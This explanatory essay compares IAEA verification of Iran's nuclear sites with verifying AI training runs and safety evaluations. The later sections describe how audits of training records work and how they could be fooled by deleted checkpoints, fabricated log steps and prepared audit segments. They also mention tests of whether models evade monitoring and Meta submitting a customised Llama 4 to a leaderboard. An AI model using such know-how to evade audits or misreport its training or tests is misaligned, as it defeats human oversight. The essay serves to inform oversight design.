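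Part of the case against Iraq rested on documents about an alleged purchase of uranium from Niger. The IAEA compared them with genuine correspondence from Niger's government, and ElBaradei told the Security Council in March 2003 that they were not authentic. Governments had already cited the alleged purchase in public.

The archive from Tehran is much larger than the Niger file, and thousands of documents that agree with one another and with satellite images are harder to forge. But analysts also misjudged Iraq by reading ambiguous purchases as nuclear because they already believed the programme existed. An analyst convinced by the archive could make the same mistake with an Iranian purchase or a demolished building.

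### What counts as corroboration

The IAEA says that all its information about Iran goes through an "extensive and rigorous corroboration process", which it applies to every state with a safeguards agreement. Its June 2020 report does not set out the steps, but its 2015 assessment explains more of its reasoning. The agency had judged its information on Iran's weapons work "overall, credible" because the information came from many independent sources, was consistent about the technical content, people, organisations and dates, and fitted what the agency already knew.

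Agreement between sources is much weaker evidence if they have copied from one another. The IAEA noticed, for example, that some Iranian publications contained passages of text and some dimensions that matched those in computer studies described by member states. The same scientists might have written both, but a forger could also have copied from the publications to make a false study look real.

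Inspectors learn more from checking details that a forger would have struggled to find out. In October 2015 they visited two workshops described in documents about fitting a new payload to an Iranian missile. The workshops existed, and their features and capabilities matched the descriptions. This makes the documents more credible, though someone who knew the workshops could have added false claims about the work done there. Iran also confirmed a significant proportion of the IAEA's information about the organisations involved, but denied that they had formed a weapons programme.

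Environmental samples can provide a more independent check. Documents can help inspectors decide where to take swipe samples and what kind of uranium to expect, and laboratory analysis can then test that expectation. At Varamin, the particles matched the conversion work that the IAEA already suspected. That match would have been a surprising coincidence if the documents had been fabricated and the site had been an ordinary salt works.

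Iran says the allegations about Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan all came from Israel. Inspectors found processed uranium at all three sites. If, for illustration, one in 20 Iranian industrial sites had such particles anyway, a forger who picked three at random would be right about all of them once in 8,000 attempts. No one can calculate the real odds, and Marivan's particles may have had nothing to do with the alleged tests. The calculation also fails if, as Iran suspects, someone planted uranium to match the documents.

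Particles can also show that the documents are incomplete, as the unexplained enriched uranium particles at Turquzabad did. According to Iran, the IAEA also reported finding particles with the same signature at Turquzabad and the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory. If so, some of the laboratory's uranium may have ended up at Turquzabad. Albright and colleagues think material from Lavisan-Shian may have been stored there as well, but matching particles at the laboratory and Turquzabad cannot show that the uranium passed through Lavisan-Shian between the two.

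When the Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, it gave particular weight to matters that did not depend on the archive alone. According to a summary of the IAEA resolution, these included that Iran had not given technically credible explanations for the uranium particles or said where the nuclear material and contaminated equipment had gone. Dismissing every document from Israel as a forgery would still leave the particles unexplained.

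## What a cleaned site and a negative sample allow one to conclude

If inspectors sample a razed site and find no uranium, the result is evidence that nobody used uranium there, but only weak evidence if the razing would have hidden it anyway. The razing itself may be evidence that someone did use uranium. The strength of that evidence depends on how often owners with nothing to hide clear their sites in the same way.

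### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine such facts: posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1, and 80% means odds of 4. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a finding is if the claim is true than if it is false. With U for the claim that people used uranium at the site and E for the finding, the rule is:

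O(U | E) = O(U) × P(E | U) / P(E | not U)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an inspector initially thinks there is a 50% chance that people used uranium at a site. If they did and the site hasn't been cleaned, samples would reveal the uranium 95% of the time and miss it the other 5%, giving a false negative. We ignore false positives for simplicity, so a negative result from an uncleaned site is 0.05 times as likely if people used uranium there as if they didn't. After a negative result, the odds that they used it fall from 1 to 0.05, and the probability falls from 50% to about 5%.

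If the owner razed a site where uranium had been present, samples might reveal the uranium only 10% of the time. A negative result would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.9, so it would lower the probability that uranium had been present only slightly, from 50% to about 47%.

Now suppose that 40% of owners who had used uranium would raze the site in these circumstances, but only 10% of owners who hadn't. The razing then has a likelihood ratio of 4, and the odds become 1 × 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, a probability of about 78%. The inspector ends up more suspicious than before, although the laboratory found nothing. The razing alone would have raised the probability to 80%, and the negative result lowers it by less than two points.

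| Evidence | Combined likelihood ratio | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched site, negative sample | 0.05 | 5% | 0.6% |
| Razed site, negative sample; razing equally likely either way | 0.9 | 47% | 9% |
| Razed site, negative sample; razing twice as likely if uranium was used | 1.8 | 64% | 17% |
| Razed site, negative sample; razing four times as likely if uranium was used | 3.6 | 78% | 29% |

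If innocent owners demolished buildings as often as guilty ones, the likelihood ratio for the razing would be one and the estimate would stay at 47%. The starting estimate matters just as much, since two analysts who agree about every satellite image and sample can still disagree about the site if one began at 50% and the other at 10%.

### How suspicious is a demolition?

For a real site, nobody has measured how often guilty owners demolish their main buildings compared with innocent owners. Analysts could use satellite images to count how many similar military sites in the same country lost their main buildings over a similar period. If few of those sites had anything to do with uranium, the count would give a rough rate for innocent owners. There are too few confirmed cases to estimate the rate for guilty owners.

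Timing should change the likelihood ratio considerably. An innocent ministry might demolish a building at any time, but it has a reason to wait if inspectors have just asked to see it. The works at Parchin, which followed such a request, should therefore have a higher ratio than the demolition at Varamin, which came 15 years before the IAEA asked about the site. In principle, the ratio could be below one if owners with something to hide usually leave a site alone to avoid attention.

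The ratio is lower if some uranium-free sites hide other secrets. Suppose that half of them do, such as work on biological or conventional weapons, and that their owners raze them as readily as owners who had used uranium. With the example's numbers, 25% of uranium-free sites would then be razed instead of 10%. The ratio would drop from 4 to 1.6, and the final figure from 78% to 59%. This matters for Lavisan-Shian, which an opposition group had named as a biological weapons centre before the buildings were razed.

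An analyst can also easily count the razing twice. Satellite images of bare ground helped bring Lavisan-Shian to the inspectors' attention. If the analyst's 50% already reflects those images, the only remaining multiplier is the 0.9 for the negative sample.

### How courts treat destroyed evidence

Lawyers call the destruction of evidence spoliation. An American judge may respond to it by telling jurors they may infer that the lost evidence would have hurt the party that destroyed it. This adverse inference relies on the same reasoning as the factor of four, which is that people have more reason to destroy harmful evidence than helpful evidence.

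Since 2015, a rule has let federal courts infer that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party acted with "intent to deprive" its opponent of them. The committee behind the rule reasoned that even gross negligence does not logically support that inference. In the example's terms, a careless loss has a likelihood ratio of about one.

In *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a trial judge's refusal to instruct the jury on the inference despite suspicious circumstances. Richard Hoffer had sued police officers over an arrest in which one of them used a taser on him. That officer testified that the video of the first use "had somehow been overwritten". Hoffer's girlfriend testified that she had seen another officer at the station holding a USB drive and heard her say that it showed "everything that we did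 and nothing that he did". But it was not clear that the missing video had ever existed, and the officers had openly described two uses of the taser, which made a cover-up less plausible. Hoffer's lawyer could still mention the missing video in her closing argument, and the jury found for the officers. The appeals court also held that a party need only show that intent was more likely than not.

Courts have other grounds for refusing an adverse inference. Joseph (2015), in *Rule 37(e)*, explains that a party has no general duty to preserve evidence until a lawsuit is pending or reasonably foreseeable. Electronic records also don't count as lost if they can be found elsewhere. Some requests do succeed. In *Tittel v City of New York* (2025), a New York state appeals court left an adverse inference in place against the city over a missing video, and also barred the city from introducing some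 of its evidence.

The strict rule on intent covers only electronic records. For physical evidence, which is closer to a building or its soil, the Second Circuit kept an older rule under which negligence can be enough. Joseph describes a case in which a plaintiff sued General Motors over a car but destroyed it, perhaps only through negligence, before the company could test it. Without having to decide what the car would have shown, the court held that the claim should be dismissed whatever the motive, because General Motors could no longer defend itself properly.

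A court can respond to destroyed evidence in two ways. It can infer what the evidence contained, which usually depends on the motive for destroying it, or it can remedy the harm to the other side, which may not depend on motive. The second is a better model for inspectors, who can often measure what they lost in a demolition but seldom know why it happened.

Disputes between states have produced less consistent results. Scharf and Day (2012), in *The International Court of Justice's Treatment of Circumstantial Evidence and Adverse Inferences*, contrast two cases in which one side had sole access to important evidence and did not produce it. The court drew liberal inferences against that side in *Corfu Channel*, its first case, but declined to do so in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, although the circumstances seemed similar.

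Serbia had handed over records of its Supreme Defence Council with passages removed. According to IWPR's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?*, Bosnia's representative, Sakib Softic, said the judges refused to order the full versions because they already had enough evidence. In a dissent from the judgment, ICJ (2007), the court's vice-president argued that the court should have demanded unedited copies and, if Serbia refused, drawn inferences more freely. Demanding the evidence before drawing inferences works better for withheld papers than for razed buildings, because a state can still produce the papers.

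### May a safeguards body reason this way?

In 2015 the IAEA concluded that the works at Parchin had "seriously undermined" verification. It reasoned much as the court did about the car, describing the damage to its own work rather than what Iran had hidden. To find Iran guilty, the agency would have had to infer a motive from the rebuilding, and then a particular activity from that motive.

Iran objects even to the milder kind of reasoning. In a June 2025 note circulated by the IAEA, it wrote that the agency "is not a judiciary body" and complained that the agency portrayed "even routine development projects" as evidence of sanitization. Iran is right that the IAEA is poorly placed to judge motives, since it cannot compel witnesses as a court can and the governments on its Board vote partly on political grounds. But the IAEA's job is to give assurance that a state's declarations are correct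 and complete, and it can withhold that assurance simply because it could not check them, without proving wrongdoing.

Ignoring cleaning would also give guilty states a reason to do it. In the worked example, a guilty state that razes its site cuts the chance of discovery from 95% to 10%, and it loses little by doing so if inspectors treat the razing as neutral. At Lavisan-Shian, the levelling of the ground was even one of the IAEA's reasons for ending its inquiry in 2022. The Second Circuit raised a similar concern about the adverse inference, warning that too strict a standard of proof could defeat its deterrent purpose.

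It seems reasonable for inspectors to treat a clean-up as a reason to investigate further and to withhold assurance. To treat it as proof that a state used uranium, they would need to know how much more likely a state is to clean a site if it used uranium than if it did not, and they have no good way to estimate that.

### The resolution of June 2025

The IAEA's language had become more pointed by May 2025. Ynet's *UN nuclear watchdog* quotes the agency as writing that Iran "has sanitised locations as listed in this report, which has impeded agency verification activities". The complaint was still about the effect on verification, but "sanitised" implies a purpose, while "activities", the agency's word in 2015, was neutral.

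On 12 June the Board of Governors voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, according to Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*. The resolution, published by the IAEA, mentions sanitization twice, both times in the preamble, which gives the Board's reasons.

In the first passage, the Board regretted that Iran had failed to cooperate despite opportunities since 2019, and listed "sanitizing locations" among the failures. But of the clean-ups at the four sites, only the one at Marivan clearly took place in that period.

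In the second, the Board wrote that Iran had pursued "activities consistent with concealment efforts, including extensive sanitization", and that this and its lack of cooperation significantly impeded verification. The phrase "consistent with" covers only half of a likelihood ratio. One would expect a demolition from a government that is hiding something, but the Board did not discuss how often one would expect it from a government that isn't.

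Neither of the Board's two main findings mentions sanitization. The Board found Iran non-compliant for failing to provide "full and timely cooperation" about undeclared material and activities. It also found that the agency was "not able to verify" that Iran had not diverted nuclear material to weapons. The first finding does cover sanitization indirectly, by referring to the failures detailed in the May report, which included it. But the Board could have left out both passages and still pointed to unexplained uranium particles and missing equipment.

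Iran's foreign ministry and atomic energy organisation called the resolution politically motivated and said that no IAEA report had found any diversion. But the Board had found only that the agency could not rule diversion out, and had not accused Iran of it. The same finding can be true of a state that has diverted nothing.

A year later the IAEA Board returned to the subject in a resolution passed by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. The Board recalled the non-compliance finding but did not mention sanitization. By then it was more worried about enriched uranium that Iran had declared but inspectors had been unable to check for a year.

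### Can an innocent state clear itself?

Adverse inference can increase suspicion of an innocent state. Suppose a ministry razed a laboratory for ordinary reasons and had never used uranium there. Swipes from the walls could have helped to clear it, but the walls are gone. In the worked example, a negative result from the untouched building would have cut the suspicion to 5%. After the razing, even a perfect laboratory report leaves it at 47%, or 78% if inspectors hold the razing against the ministry. More soil samples would hardly help.

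The usual reply is that a state that knows it is under suspicion can halt work and let inspectors in early. In the example, an innocent state that does this is certain to test negative, while a guilty one has a 95% chance of exposure. An offer of early access is therefore some evidence of innocence even before anyone analyses a sample. Iran could have made such an offer when the IAEA asked to visit the building at Parchin in 2012.

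Giving inspectors access has helped Iran before. The IAEA had information that the Gchine uranium mine might have supplied secret nuclear work between 2000 and 2003. After managed access in 2014, the IAEA concluded that activity at the mine was consistent with Iran's declarations and that the mine could not have produced a substantial amount of nuclear material before 2006. This largely answered the question of whether the mine had been a significant source of secret uranium. It did not remove every suspicion, and Albright and colleagues still count the mine as an Amad Plan site.

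The Syrian case shows that inspectors can still establish what a site was after a government has levelled it, if they later gain access. *UN watchdog finds uranium traces at suspected Syrian former nuclear site* (iNFOnews) reports that Israel bombed a building at Deir el-Zour in 2007, and that Syria then levelled the ground and never fully answered the IAEA's questions. After Bashar al-Assad fell in late 2024, the new government let inspectors in. By 29 August 2026, excavation had uncovered cooling infrastructure consistent with a nuclear reactor, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The IAEA confirmed that the building had been a reactor under construction and that about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal lay at a connected location. It declared its outstanding questions resolved, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

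The Syrian case only partly supports the reply, because access settled it by confirming the suspicion. The new government also had little reason to protect its predecessor. A reactor's cooling system is much harder to erase than dust from a drilled metal disc, so digging at Lavisan-Shian would be far less likely to give a clear answer.

Early access also doesn't help a state that demolished a building before anyone asked about it. The state can offer contracts, photographs and the names of former staff, but after 15 or 20 years some of these will be missing, and the gaps may look like evasion. The American rule on preserving evidence suggests a fairer approach, which is to hold a demolition against a state only if it already knew, or should have expected, that inspectors would be interested. By that test, the works at Parchin count against Iran and the demolition of Varamin counts much less.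 Lavisan-Shian is a borderline case, because the opposition group had named the site but the IAEA had not yet asked to see it.

Even prompt access cannot clear a state of weapons work done without uranium, because a negative sample then has a likelihood ratio close to one even if nobody has sanitized the building. An innocent state may also hesitate to grant early access because real samples, unlike those in the example, can produce false positives. It might have to explain particles from imports that it did not know were contaminated.

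## Records of AI training: what survives deletion

Inspectors found uranium at Varamin 16 years after the site's demolition. An inspector who arrived that late at a data centre would find much less, because computers reused for new work keep almost nothing of the old work unless somebody saved it. What the inspector could learn about a past AI training run would depend mostly on which records the developer had made and kept.

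A large AI model consists of billions of numbers called weights, which start out random. In training, a program feeds the model a batch of data, measures how wrong its predictions are (the "loss") and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this step many thousands of times. It periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the other values needed to resume the run. A training log lists the loss and other measurements at each step. Large runs use computing clusters, where thousands of specialised chips work together for weeks or months.

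### What a late inspector would find

The buildings, chips, power lines and cooling equipment would probably still be there after the records were deleted. They show how much computing a developer could have done, but little about what it computed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, put the share of a chip's capacity in use at below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and how well engineers have set it up. In 30 days, 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second would do about 2.6 × 10^23 operations at 1% use and 2.3 × 10^25 at 90%. The building would look the same in either case, or if the chips had been used all month to answer customers' questions.

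Measurements taken while a chip is running can reveal more. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) detected at least 99.9% of short recordings of undeclared training from the current a single chip drew. But someone has to attach the sensor beforehand, because the current leaves no trace for an inspector to measure a year later.

Weights, training data, code and logs are far more informative, and an inspector with all of them could reconstruct most of a training run. But they are files on the developer's machines, and the developer can delete or edit them without leaving a trace like the bare earth at Lavisan-Shian.

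The model itself is the nearest equivalent to a uranium particle. Models memorise some of their training data, especially what they saw most recently, so a checkpoint contains some evidence of how it was made. A developer cannot recall copies of weights it has released. But unreleased weights are as easy to delete as any other file, and even a released model reveals little about the failed or secret runs that came before it.

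People's memories also survive deletion. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, any of whom might report a violation. Chip suppliers and cloud companies keep their own invoices, much as foreign suppliers had records of Iran's purchases. Such evidence could show that a training run took place, but seldom what data it used.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reviews the nuclear agency's methods one by one for possible use in AI governance. Environmental sampling looks like one of the hardest to copy. It works because people who handle uranium unintentionally scatter traces of it, but computation leaves very little behind by accident. Evidence about a training run therefore usually has to be secured in advance.

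### Fixing a record before anyone disputes it

A developer can do this without showing its files to anyone at the time:

1. It puts a file, such as a checkpoint, through a public formula that produces a short string of characters called a hash. Changing one digit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same one.
2. It lodges the hash with someone it does not control, such as a regulator or a public ledger, who records the date. The file stays with the developer.
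3. If a dispute arises later, the developer gives the file to an inspector.
4. The inspector computes the hash again and compares it with the one on record.

A matching hash shows that the developer has not changed the file since lodging the hash. It does not show that the contents were true, or that the developer lodged hashes for everything it did. The IAEA's seal on Iran's uranium waste had the same weakness. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *ReplayAudit* that an auditor cannot take training logs as truthful merely because the developer has sealed them.

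Registering a separate hash for every file would be cumbersome, so most proposals use a Merkle tree. The developer hashes each file, then hashes those hashes together in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash covers them all. The developer can later show an inspector one file and prove that it belonged to the set without revealing the others. In *SciCheck* (2026), a proposal for checking scientists' training runs, the scientist builds a tree at the end of each pass through the data and records the final hash on a ledger.

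A hash of a deleted file would let an inspector know that the file had existed on a particular date and that the developer could no longer produce it, though it could not restore the file. Knowing that the file had existed removes one of the difficulties in Hoffer's lawsuit, where it was unclear whether the missing video had ever existed. In Xia and colleagues' system, a missing file counts as a failed audit. The inspector would still have to judge whether the developer had lost the file carelessly or destroyed it on purpose.

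Cost would be a weak excuse for losing the files. A checkpoint for a model with a trillion weights might take up about 10 terabytes, if the developer stores each weight in two bytes and its associated working figures in eight. At the storage price Baker and colleagues cite, $90 for two terabytes, the drives for 1,000 such checkpoints would cost about $450,000, which is small beside the cost of training a model of that size. They also estimate that storing users' questions to a model would add 0.01% or less to the cost of answering them. User privacy is a more serious objection. One remedy Baker and colleagues suggest is to keep the data for only a few days, which would not help an inspector who came a year later.

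### Checking a record by re-running parts of it

An auditor can check whether a sealed record is true by repeating some of the work. Each training step starts from a known state and a known batch of data, so anyone with both should be able to reproduce the result. According to *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), matching hashes show that nobody has tampered with the stored data, while recomputation shows that the calculation was done correctly.

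Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that chips log occasional snapshots of the weights, so that a developer would later have to produce a training history that led to them. Repeating every run would take as much compute as the original runs, so an auditor would repeat only selected segments. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) added less compute-intensive tests for every segment, including whether each checkpoint had memorised the data it had supposedly just seen. These tests matter because a segment can be reproducible without being part of an honest history. Baker and colleagues call them powerful but note that they have had only limited testing.

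The developer must seal its records before anyone chooses which segments to check. Otherwise, it could prepare only the segments it knew the auditor would check. *OVIG* (2026) uses a sealed commitment for this reason, and in SciCheck the choice depends on a random number generated only after the sealing. SciCheck also lets the scientist delete the segments that were not chosen, which saves storage but prevents a later inspector from ever checking them.

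The chance of catching a false record depends on how much of it is false. If k of the record's N steps are wrong and the auditor checks s steps at random, the chance of checking at least one wrong step is 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Xia and colleagues give the results for ten checks in a run of 200 steps. The last column applies the same formula to 74 checks.

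| Wrong steps out of 200 | Chance of choosing one with 10 checks | With 74 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 37% |
| 5 | 23% | 90% |
| 10 | 41% | 99% |

Random checks are good at exposing large-scale fabrication in a training record but poor at finding a single altered step. If a tenth of a long training run was fabricated, 29 randomly chosen segments would include a fabricated one about 95% of the time, regardless of the run's exact length. But a small alteration can still matter a great deal, because a few data points can be enough to give a model a hidden behaviour.

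Xia and colleagues tested their system on a model with seven billion weights, which they fine-tuned (trained further for a particular use) for 100 steps. They planted two false log entries and one step that left the weights unadjusted. The auditing program drew ten steps at random, accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, where the logged size of the adjustment was zero and the recalculated size was about 0.085. It caught the other two errors when the researchers directed it to those steps, and it passed an honest run. Training had taken about 363 seconds and the audit took about 145, or 40% as long. The audit repeated 34 steps before stopping at the eighth check, partly because each check has to start from an earlier checkpoint and work forward.

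The researchers also tried to save time by concentrating on steps whose logged figures looked unusual. This cut the time needed for a given chance of detection by 49% and 67% for two sets of planted errors in the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, but increased it by 38% for skipped adjustments. The researchers chose the number of checks using their knowledge of the planted errors, which a real auditor would not have.

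#### Getting the same answer twice

Two computers can run the same training step correctly and still get slightly different results, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first and then adds their sum to 100, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, and different chips group them differently.

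An auditor can allow for small differences in the results, as *Trusting What You Cannot See* does, or the developer can force every calculation to follow a fixed order so that they match exactly. Xia and colleagues chose exact matching and reproduced all 2,100 steps they tested across several models. Their method made training 13% to 50% slower for models with seven billion weights, almost entirely because of the fixed order. Computing the hashes added less than 1%. The auditor also needed the same type of chip and the same software as the developer.

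Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed that last condition in *OPEN-1B*. Their company, Gensyn, trained a model with 1.6 billion weights so that anyone can repeat any step on ordinary hardware, including a home computer, and get exactly the same result. Gensyn published the training data, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Since no volunteer could repeat the whole run, the company hopes many people will each check a few steps and together cover all of them, which would also deal with the problem of the single altered step. Training took about a month on 48 chips and cost roughly five times as much as an optimised run. Partly because of the cost, Gensyn used far less data than the makers of a comparable model did, and its model does worse on standard tests.

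*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproducibility a "tractable engineering problem", and these results support that. But they come from small models and from developers who wanted the check to work. A company training a leading model would have to accept a slower run and let an auditor handle its weights and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest re-running the training on a cluster that both sides have secured, so that the auditor learns the result without taking the files away.

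### Whether there was another run

A successful re-run supports the developer's declared history of that run, but it cannot rule out undeclared runs. IAEA inspectors likewise have to check both that a declaration is correct and that it is complete, and in both fields completeness is harder to check.

Baker and colleagues propose comparing the time that a cluster's chips were active with the time its declared work should have taken, much like the uranium accounts at the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory. In a 30-day month, 10,000 busy chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the declared runs account for 6.5 million, about 10% is unaccounted for. The gap might come from a secret run or from inefficient programming, so the method is better at ruling out large secret runs than small ones. It also requires meters that were in place while the chips were running.

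Another approach does not rely on the developer to make the record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device for a data centre's external network cables. It would hash everything that passed through, and an auditor could later demand the original data behind any hash. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would catch it 96% of the time, regardless of the total traffic. The operator could still delete the originals, but it could not choose which hashes the auditor held. The device would record the data entering and leaving the building, not the calculations inside. Nobody has built one yet, but its designers think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

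Chips could also make records themselves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) described chips that occasionally save a hash of the weights in their memory, and estimated that this was one to five years away. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposed "digital perimeters" that would commit to a cluster's traffic, according to Cankaya and colleagues. By April 2026, Harack argued in *AI Verification* that new tools could make agreements credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. That may prove right, but Baker and colleagues cautioned that many of the technologies had "yet to be built or stress-tested", and tests published since then cover only parts of such a system. None of these devices would record a training run that ended before they were installed.

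### Evidence that OpenAI held

The New York Times and other newspapers are suing OpenAI for using their articles to train its models. The case has already led to two disputes over evidence held by OpenAI.

In autumn 2024 OpenAI gave the newspapers' lawyers two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) so they could search its training data for the newspapers' articles. The lawyers said they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since 1 November. On 14 November OpenAI's engineers erased the search data on one of the machines, according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Accidentally Deleted Potential* (2024). OpenAI recovered most of it. The newspapers described the erasure as accidental and put the loss at a week's worth of results, according to Karpan's *NYT To OpenAI* (2024).

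The engineers had erased the newspapers' findings but not the training data, so the lawyers could presumably repeat their searches. Still, the inspecting side had left the only copy of its work on a machine the other side controlled. Depositing hashes of the files elsewhere would not have helped, because a hash can only show that something was lost. The lawyers needed a second copy somewhere else, much as the IAEA sends its swipe samples to several laboratories.

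The second dispute concerned ChatGPT's output logs, the stored records of its responses to users. The newspapers alleged that OpenAI had been deleting a significant portion of them since December 2023. On 13 May 2025, federal magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all the logs it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected that it already retained tens of billions of conversations, that the deleted ones would add nothing, and that the judge had disregarded users' privacy. Three days later, Wang refused to reconsider (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025).

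She was mainly concerned that the deleted conversations might differ from the rest. She had earlier imagined a user who got newspaper articles out of ChatGPT without paying, heard about the lawsuit and asked OpenAI to delete the conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June, saying it was a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats for that reason.

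Even billions of surviving logs might give the wrong rate if users deleted some kinds of conversations more often than others. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million conversations reproduce an article, and that users delete half of those but only 5% of the others. The true rate is 0.1%, but the rate among the surviving conversations is about 0.05%. A larger sample of the surviving conversations would measure that lower rate more precisely without bringing it closer to the true one. The comparison of Iran's cleaned sites has the same problem.

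The preservation order could not restore what OpenAI had deleted before May 2025. In October the court approved an agreement that ended the duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. OpenAI (2025) said that it would keep a limited set of data from April to September 2025, accessible only to a small legal and security team, and would keep fighting the newspapers' demands.

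### What the law requires developers to keep

In the United States, the duty to preserve evidence begins when a lawsuit is foreseeable, and by then a training run may be long over. An inspector would need a duty that applied from the start of the run.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to write technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Some openly released models are exempt. The documentation must describe how the developer trained and tested the model, where the data came from and how much computing the training took. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice also promise to keep each version of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market.

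California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. If they remove sensitive passages from these documents, they must keep the full text for five years. New York's legislature passed a stricter rule in June 2025 that would have required developers to keep detailed records of their safety tests for as long as a model was in use and for five years afterward. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

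These provisions cover documents that describe a model. They do not require a developer to keep its checkpoints or submit any hashes. A company could comply with the European and Californian rules and still delete every intermediate checkpoint, leaving an auditor with a careful account of the training but no way to re-run any of it.

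## AI safety tests run and reported by the developers themselves

An auditor who re-runs a company's training can learn how it made a model, but not whether the model is dangerous. People test for that with evaluations, in which they give a model questions or tasks and score what it does. An evaluation might measure whether a model helps a user make a weapon or tries to get around the software that monitors it. Developers run many of these tests on their own computers and decide which results to publish.

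### Who chooses the test and who runs it

In the simplest arrangement, a developer picks the tests for its own model, runs them and announces the results, so the evidence is self-reported. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), when the company calls a Claude model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built.

Outsiders can also help design a test that the developer then runs. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how, for the launch of gpt-oss, OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could retrain the model to be dangerously capable in areas such as biology or hacking. OpenAI released the model's weights to the public. It did the retraining itself and spent several weeks showing outside assessors its methods and results. It adopted some of their recommendations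 and published its reasons for rejecting others.

Outsiders can also test the model if the developer gives them access. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, did this in February and March 2026. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR could also read the models' raw chains of thought, the text they write while working through a problem.

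The 2015 sampling at Parchin most resembles an AI safety test that outsiders choose and the developer runs. The IAEA and Iran agreed on the spots, Iranian staff wiped them with cloths to collect samples, and the agency had the cloths analysed. But a developer that hands over only a score has also done the analysis. To match Parchin, it would have to hand over everything the model wrote so that the outsiders could score it.

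In autumn 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, and time with its researchers, but could refuse individual requests. It also reports that METR did not try the unreleased models itself. If so, METR's analysis was independent, but most of the figures came from Anthropic.

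### Llama 4: one version on the leaderboard, another for release

A test result is useful only if people know which model produced it. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its score on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta credited the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version", according to its announcement as quoted in a reader's comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog. The scores work like chess ratings, so a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their matchups.

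Users then noticed that the version on the leaderboard was not the one they could download. LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the ranked version to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In these, the experimental version gave longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

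Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled its entry correctly. The name on the leaderboard contained the word "Experimental", but many people would have assumed that the score belonged to the model they could use. LMArena changed its policies afterwards.

The case shows that outside testing can mislead, as self-reporting can. LMArena ran the comparisons and members of the public judged them, so Meta had no control over the scoring, but the result was still misleading because Meta chose which model to submit. At Parchin, the satellite positioning and video were supposed to prevent the equivalent problem, a clean sample taken from the wrong room.

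Users could catch the discrepancy because Meta had released the weights. If a model is available only through the developer's servers, outsiders cannot easily tell whether they are using the tested version. A hash of the weights would help an inspector who was allowed to check it. But a model's behaviour also depends on the developer's added instructions and filters, which can change while the weights stay the same.

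Developers sometimes have good reasons to test a version other than the one they release. OpenAI has given outside testers models with fewer safeguards so that they could measure what the underlying model can do. It also told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies, that outside testers of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates for release. Neither practice is misleading if the report states which version produced which result.

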